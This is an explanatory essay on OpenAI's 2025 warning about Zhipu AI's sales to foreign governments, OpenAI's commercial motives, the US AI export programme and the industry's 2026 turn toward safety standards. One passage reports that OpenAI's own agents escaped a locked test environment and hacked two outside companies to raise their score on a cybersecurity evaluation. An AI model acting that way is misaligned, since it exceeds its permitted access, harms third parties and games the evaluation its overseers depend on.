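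The Ministry of Commerce led the discussions, which covered both open and closed models. Officials also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. ChinaTechNews.com's *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) added that the measures might cover only future models and might never take effect. Concern about powerful American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had led Beijing to guard its own more closely, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Days later, news came out of the memo by Tang, one of Zhipu's founders, which put him at odds with at least some officials.

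Beijing does not appear to have adopted any such restriction as of early December 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August, after the talks. The News International blamed the delay of its next model, GLM-5.5, on the American limits on data centres and on tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Informal pressure from Beijing would be harder to detect, since a company can delay a release without giving the real reason.

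The talks fit poorly with OpenAI's account of a Communist Party intent on getting other governments to adopt Chinese AI. A state that wanted foreign ministries to depend on Chinese models would have little reason to keep the best ones from them, unless it had come to value secrecy more than influence. Zhipu's customers also face a risk, because they need the company for new versions that Beijing might withhold, and a government that chose Zhipu to avoid depending on Washington could end up depending on Beijing.

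## OpenAI as a competitor and a source of intelligence

OpenAI was itself selling to governments when it warned about Zhipu. It published the warning in a newsletter for Washington readers with the tagline "AI for DC". The same issue included an essay on "cautious optimism" about AI and a suggestion that readers ask ChatGPT to put the city's June heat in perspective. OpenAI credited the findings to its own analysts without naming them or explaining their methods. Axios had the story as an exclusive, which companies often offer a news outlet in the hope of prominent coverage. On its forum, OpenAI (2025) summarised the issue as tracking "China's accelerating AI outreach through Zhipu AI", wording that presents Zhipu as an instrument of the state.

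OpenAI did not ask for any specific measure, such as new sanctions on Zhipu or financing for American exporters. It ended by promising to keep reporting on the Chinese party's progress with foreign governments "as we build out our work on OpenAI for Countries", its own sales programme.

### What OpenAI could see and what it stood to gain

Companies that sell to governments can learn things their own diplomats miss. A ministry comparing suppliers may tell one salesperson what another has offered, including the price and who would run the servers. An embassy might learn of a Chinese offer only after the ministry had signed, too late to propose an alternative. OpenAI was well placed to hear of such offers. Schwartz reported that its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, was in Malaysia promoting OpenAI for Countries four weeks before the post. Publishing the warning, rather than briefing officials privately,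 also let journalists and Zhipu challenge OpenAI's claims. The warning about Malaysia looked more credible six months later, when Zhipu's national platform went live there.

Little in the item required this kind of access, though. OpenAI drew on a public remark by Zhipu's chairman, a funding round, the Entity List and "some Chinese media". Its list of projects includes "an unidentified Belt and Road country", which suggests that its analysts were working from a document that left out the name. A contact in the ministry concerned would have known the country. OpenAI also quoted the phrase "responsible, transparent and audit-ready" without saying who had used it.

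OpenAI had plenty to gain from the warning because it was looking for government partners in the same regions as Zhipu. It publicly said that Zhipu had close ties to the Chinese state and was on a US blacklist for helping its military. That gives ministers a new reason to worry about how the US government would react to a contract with Zhipu, which benefits OpenAI whether or not the details are right.

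OpenAI also faced opposition at home, where some China hawks saw its Gulf data-centre project as a national security risk. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had publicly defended the investment in May. The more active Zhipu appeared in the Emirates, the easier it became to argue that an American company should get there first. Quartz remarked that Zhipu's aims, as OpenAI described them, were "pretty much what OpenAI is trying to do on behalf of U.S. interests".

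OpenAI's claims may be true even though it competes with Zhipu. But it would have wanted to publish such a warning if it were true and quite possibly if it were half true, so readers can infer very little from its publication and have to judge the claims by the evidence. Even accurate claims can mislead when a competitor selects them, because it has no reason to mention the ministries that turned Zhipu down or how small Zhipu's sales were.

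OpenAI may have had good reasons to hold some evidence back. An official who tells OpenAI about a competitor's offer could lose their job if the details came out. That concern doesn't apply to the Chinese sources that OpenAI said corroborated its claim about the Dubai safety lab. If they were news articles, OpenAI could have linked to them.

OpenAI is more credible in its threat reports, one of which it quoted in the same item. These cover people who misuse its own services, for example to write propaganda. When OpenAI describes how a Chinese influence operation used ChatGPT, its investigators can read what the operators typed, and admitting that criminals or spies used its product is at least a little embarrassing. Outsiders mostly can't see these records, so they still have to trust OpenAI's choice of cases and its judgement of who was behind the accounts. OpenAI has no such records of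 Zhipu's meetings in Nairobi or Hanoi, and bad news about Zhipu does it no harm.

Quoting the threat report next to the Zhipu claims probably lent the claims some of the report's authority. The quotation was reassuring, because OpenAI thought its use of AI to investigate China's covert operations was having more impact than China's use of AI to disrupt.

### "Democratic AI" and market share

In March 2025, three months before the post, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, sent the company's proposals for an AI Action Plan to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting them. He described a contest between "democratic AI" and the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's principles for democratic AI are free competition, freedom for developers and users to direct the tools, and a bar on governments using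 AI to control their citizens or coerce other states. They do not require a country to hold elections, and the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

Lehane wanted Washington to approach export controls partly as a way to win customers. Using two marketing terms, he defined the "total addressable market" as everywhere except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable addressable market" as the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails". His list of ways to expand American market share included a proposal that the government "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips", though a ban on Huawei may well have security merits too. In a separate list of security requirements for data centres that use American technology, he suggested banning Chinese equipment and models "that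 violate user privacy and create security risks".

Zhipu does not appear in the submission. Lehane's examples were DeepSeek and Huawei, and he predicted that China would spread systems like DeepSeek's through the Belt and Road Initiative by "coercing" countries that needed AI tools and infrastructure money. In June OpenAI made much the same argument about Zhipu. The prediction may have been coming true, or OpenAI may have been looking for examples of what it already believed. OpenAI described Zhipu making offers but gave no instance of coercion.

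The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, called the submission protectionism in "democratic garb". It said OpenAI wanted to ban Chinese models in every country in the top tier of the US export rules. That is a little stronger than Lehane's wording, which might cover only models that threaten privacy and security. But he also wrote that everyone who uses DeepSeek gives up both, so the qualification may not have exempted many Chinese models.

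Google made a more openly commercial argument to the same consultation, at least on the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era system that limited chip exports according to the buyer's country. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Google wanted any new rules to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and to take account of American market share. OpenAI also wanted more freedom to sell abroad, but it built its case around defeating the Chinese Communist Party. It proposed keeping the rule's three tiers and moving more countries into the top one.

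### The American AI export programme

Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, four weeks after OpenAI's post. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), sets a policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that include chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department consults other agencies and selects which packages to support. The government can then back them with loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. These packages would be similar to the "AI-in-a-box" that Zhipu was offering with Huawei, but larger and with federal financial support.

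The order closely matches OpenAI's warning, but the warning may not have prompted it. The order doesn't mention OpenAI or Zhipu, and Trump cited no source for the concern about adversaries. The administration was also heading this way before the post. In May, Sacks was already calling the Gulf investment "hugely beneficial for the United States."

If OpenAI did influence the order, it more likely did so through its March submission than through a newsletter item, because the White House had asked for proposals and Lehane had argued for actively promoting American AI abroad. He told Fox Business that the administration was "incredibly accessible" on AI strategy. That shows OpenAI got a hearing, but not that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same White House office in October that it "was pleased to see" the finished Action Plan recognise AI's importance to the country, but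 it could have been pleased without having influenced the plan. Better evidence would be an official who recalled using the June post, or a decision with a detail traceable to it, such as its list of countries, but neither seems to be public.

The programme took about a year to attract its first full round of bids. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications by July 2026. The department describes the packages as a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. By the same reasoning, federal support for a data centre that OpenAI would have built regardless helps the company's finances but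 takes no customer away from Zhipu.

The US government has since become more involved. In August 2026, Semafor cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between American and Chinese AI. Three months later, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* that the administration planned to name more than two dozen companies national champions to help them sell abroad.

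OpenAI complained that Zhipu, a company with state money and frequent contact with officials, was selling AI to foreign governments for its country's strategic benefit. Much of that description would now fit OpenAI, though an American company can refuse or sue its government at much less risk than a Chinese one. Still, a foreign ministry that hears OpenAI criticise Zhipu in 2027 will have more reason than in 2025 to wonder whose interests the criticism serves.

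### The argument over race language

Axios reported in its original story that critics warned that talk of a race with China leads people to play down real dangers, and that a rush to deploy first could put unsafe systems into use.

OpenAI's March submission gives these critics a good example, because in it the company used competition with China to argue against rules it would have found inconvenient anyway. Lehane counted "781 and counting" AI bills before US state legislatures and argued that such laws would benefit China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He wanted companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government to get protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. On copyright, he wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost the fair use defence,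 "the race for AI is effectively over".

The deeper worry is that a race makes every developer hurry. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but expects to lose if it slows down alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July 2026 that the workers had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Decoder, their statement says that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed it.

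About a week earlier, OpenAI had given cause for concern by revealing that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Describing AI development as a race makes the labs' prisoner's dilemma harder to escape, because people see little point in negotiating a slowdown with an opponent they believe will never keep to one.

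People who defend the language reply that holding back abroad also has risks. Many governments that can't get American AI will buy from Zhipu or DeepSeek, and some may adopt Chinese testing rules along with the models. Lehane warned in March 2025 that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. He gave no evidence that this had happened, but a ministry running public services on such a model would struggle to rule it out. Safeguards can also push customers away. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse data from the breach, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) described fears that American AI companies' limits on cybersecurity work would send more business to Chinese ones.

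Some of this disagreement comes from treating the competition to sell AI abroad and the competition to build more capable models as one race. Selling an existing model to a Malaysian ministry does not require OpenAI to train the next one faster or cut its tests short. The United States could compete hard for foreign customers with systems it has already tested while developing frontier models more slowly. The two competitions do affect each other, since foreign sales help pay for larger models and a long pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up. But the risk of ceding markets is mainly a reason to export American AI. It is a much weaker reason to relax safety rules at home, though OpenAI cited China partly for that purpose in March 2025.

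### From racing to shared standards

OpenAI changed its position on safety rules considerably during 2026, but some people distrusted the change. In April Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who called the company's latest policy proposals "a real improvement" on its earlier ones. He also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

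The shift went further after the July breach, which led OpenAI to pause parts of its work on frontier models. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On the day that story appeared, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements for the handful of companies building the most capable systems, and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane had told the White House eighteen months earlier that state AI laws helped China, but he now wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. He endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse.

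Lehane did not mention China this time. He still wanted American leadership, but he argued that it depended on trust, because a technical lead would matter little if governments were afraid to adopt the technology. He also accepted that open models can be the better choice where "sovereignty, security, or data-residency needs favor local deployment", which was much the same argument Zhipu had been making to governments in 2025.

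Lehane also promised that OpenAI would work with other leading labs on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". He wrote that a lab should slow down if it could not otherwise meet a shared safety bar. He thought the standards would eventually have to be international. If only American labs signed up, Zhipu and DeepSeek could carry on at full speed, so OpenAI now has a practical reason to want an understanding with them, though it used to cite them as the reason to move fast.

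OpenAI was still warning customers about Chinese models in October 2026, when its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told businesses at a conference in Dublin to consider safety and security before using them and recommended "more Western models on the cyber front". Her reported remarks were about Chinese models in general. *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), a report in the party newspaper Global Times, quoted an unnamed Chinese expert who attributed her remarks partly to commercial pressure and said there was too little technical evidence to assume that Western models are safer.

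OpenAI promised to keep reporting, but it does not appear to have published another warning that names Zhipu. The launch of the Malaysian platform and Zhipu's stock market listing would both have been obvious occasions for one.
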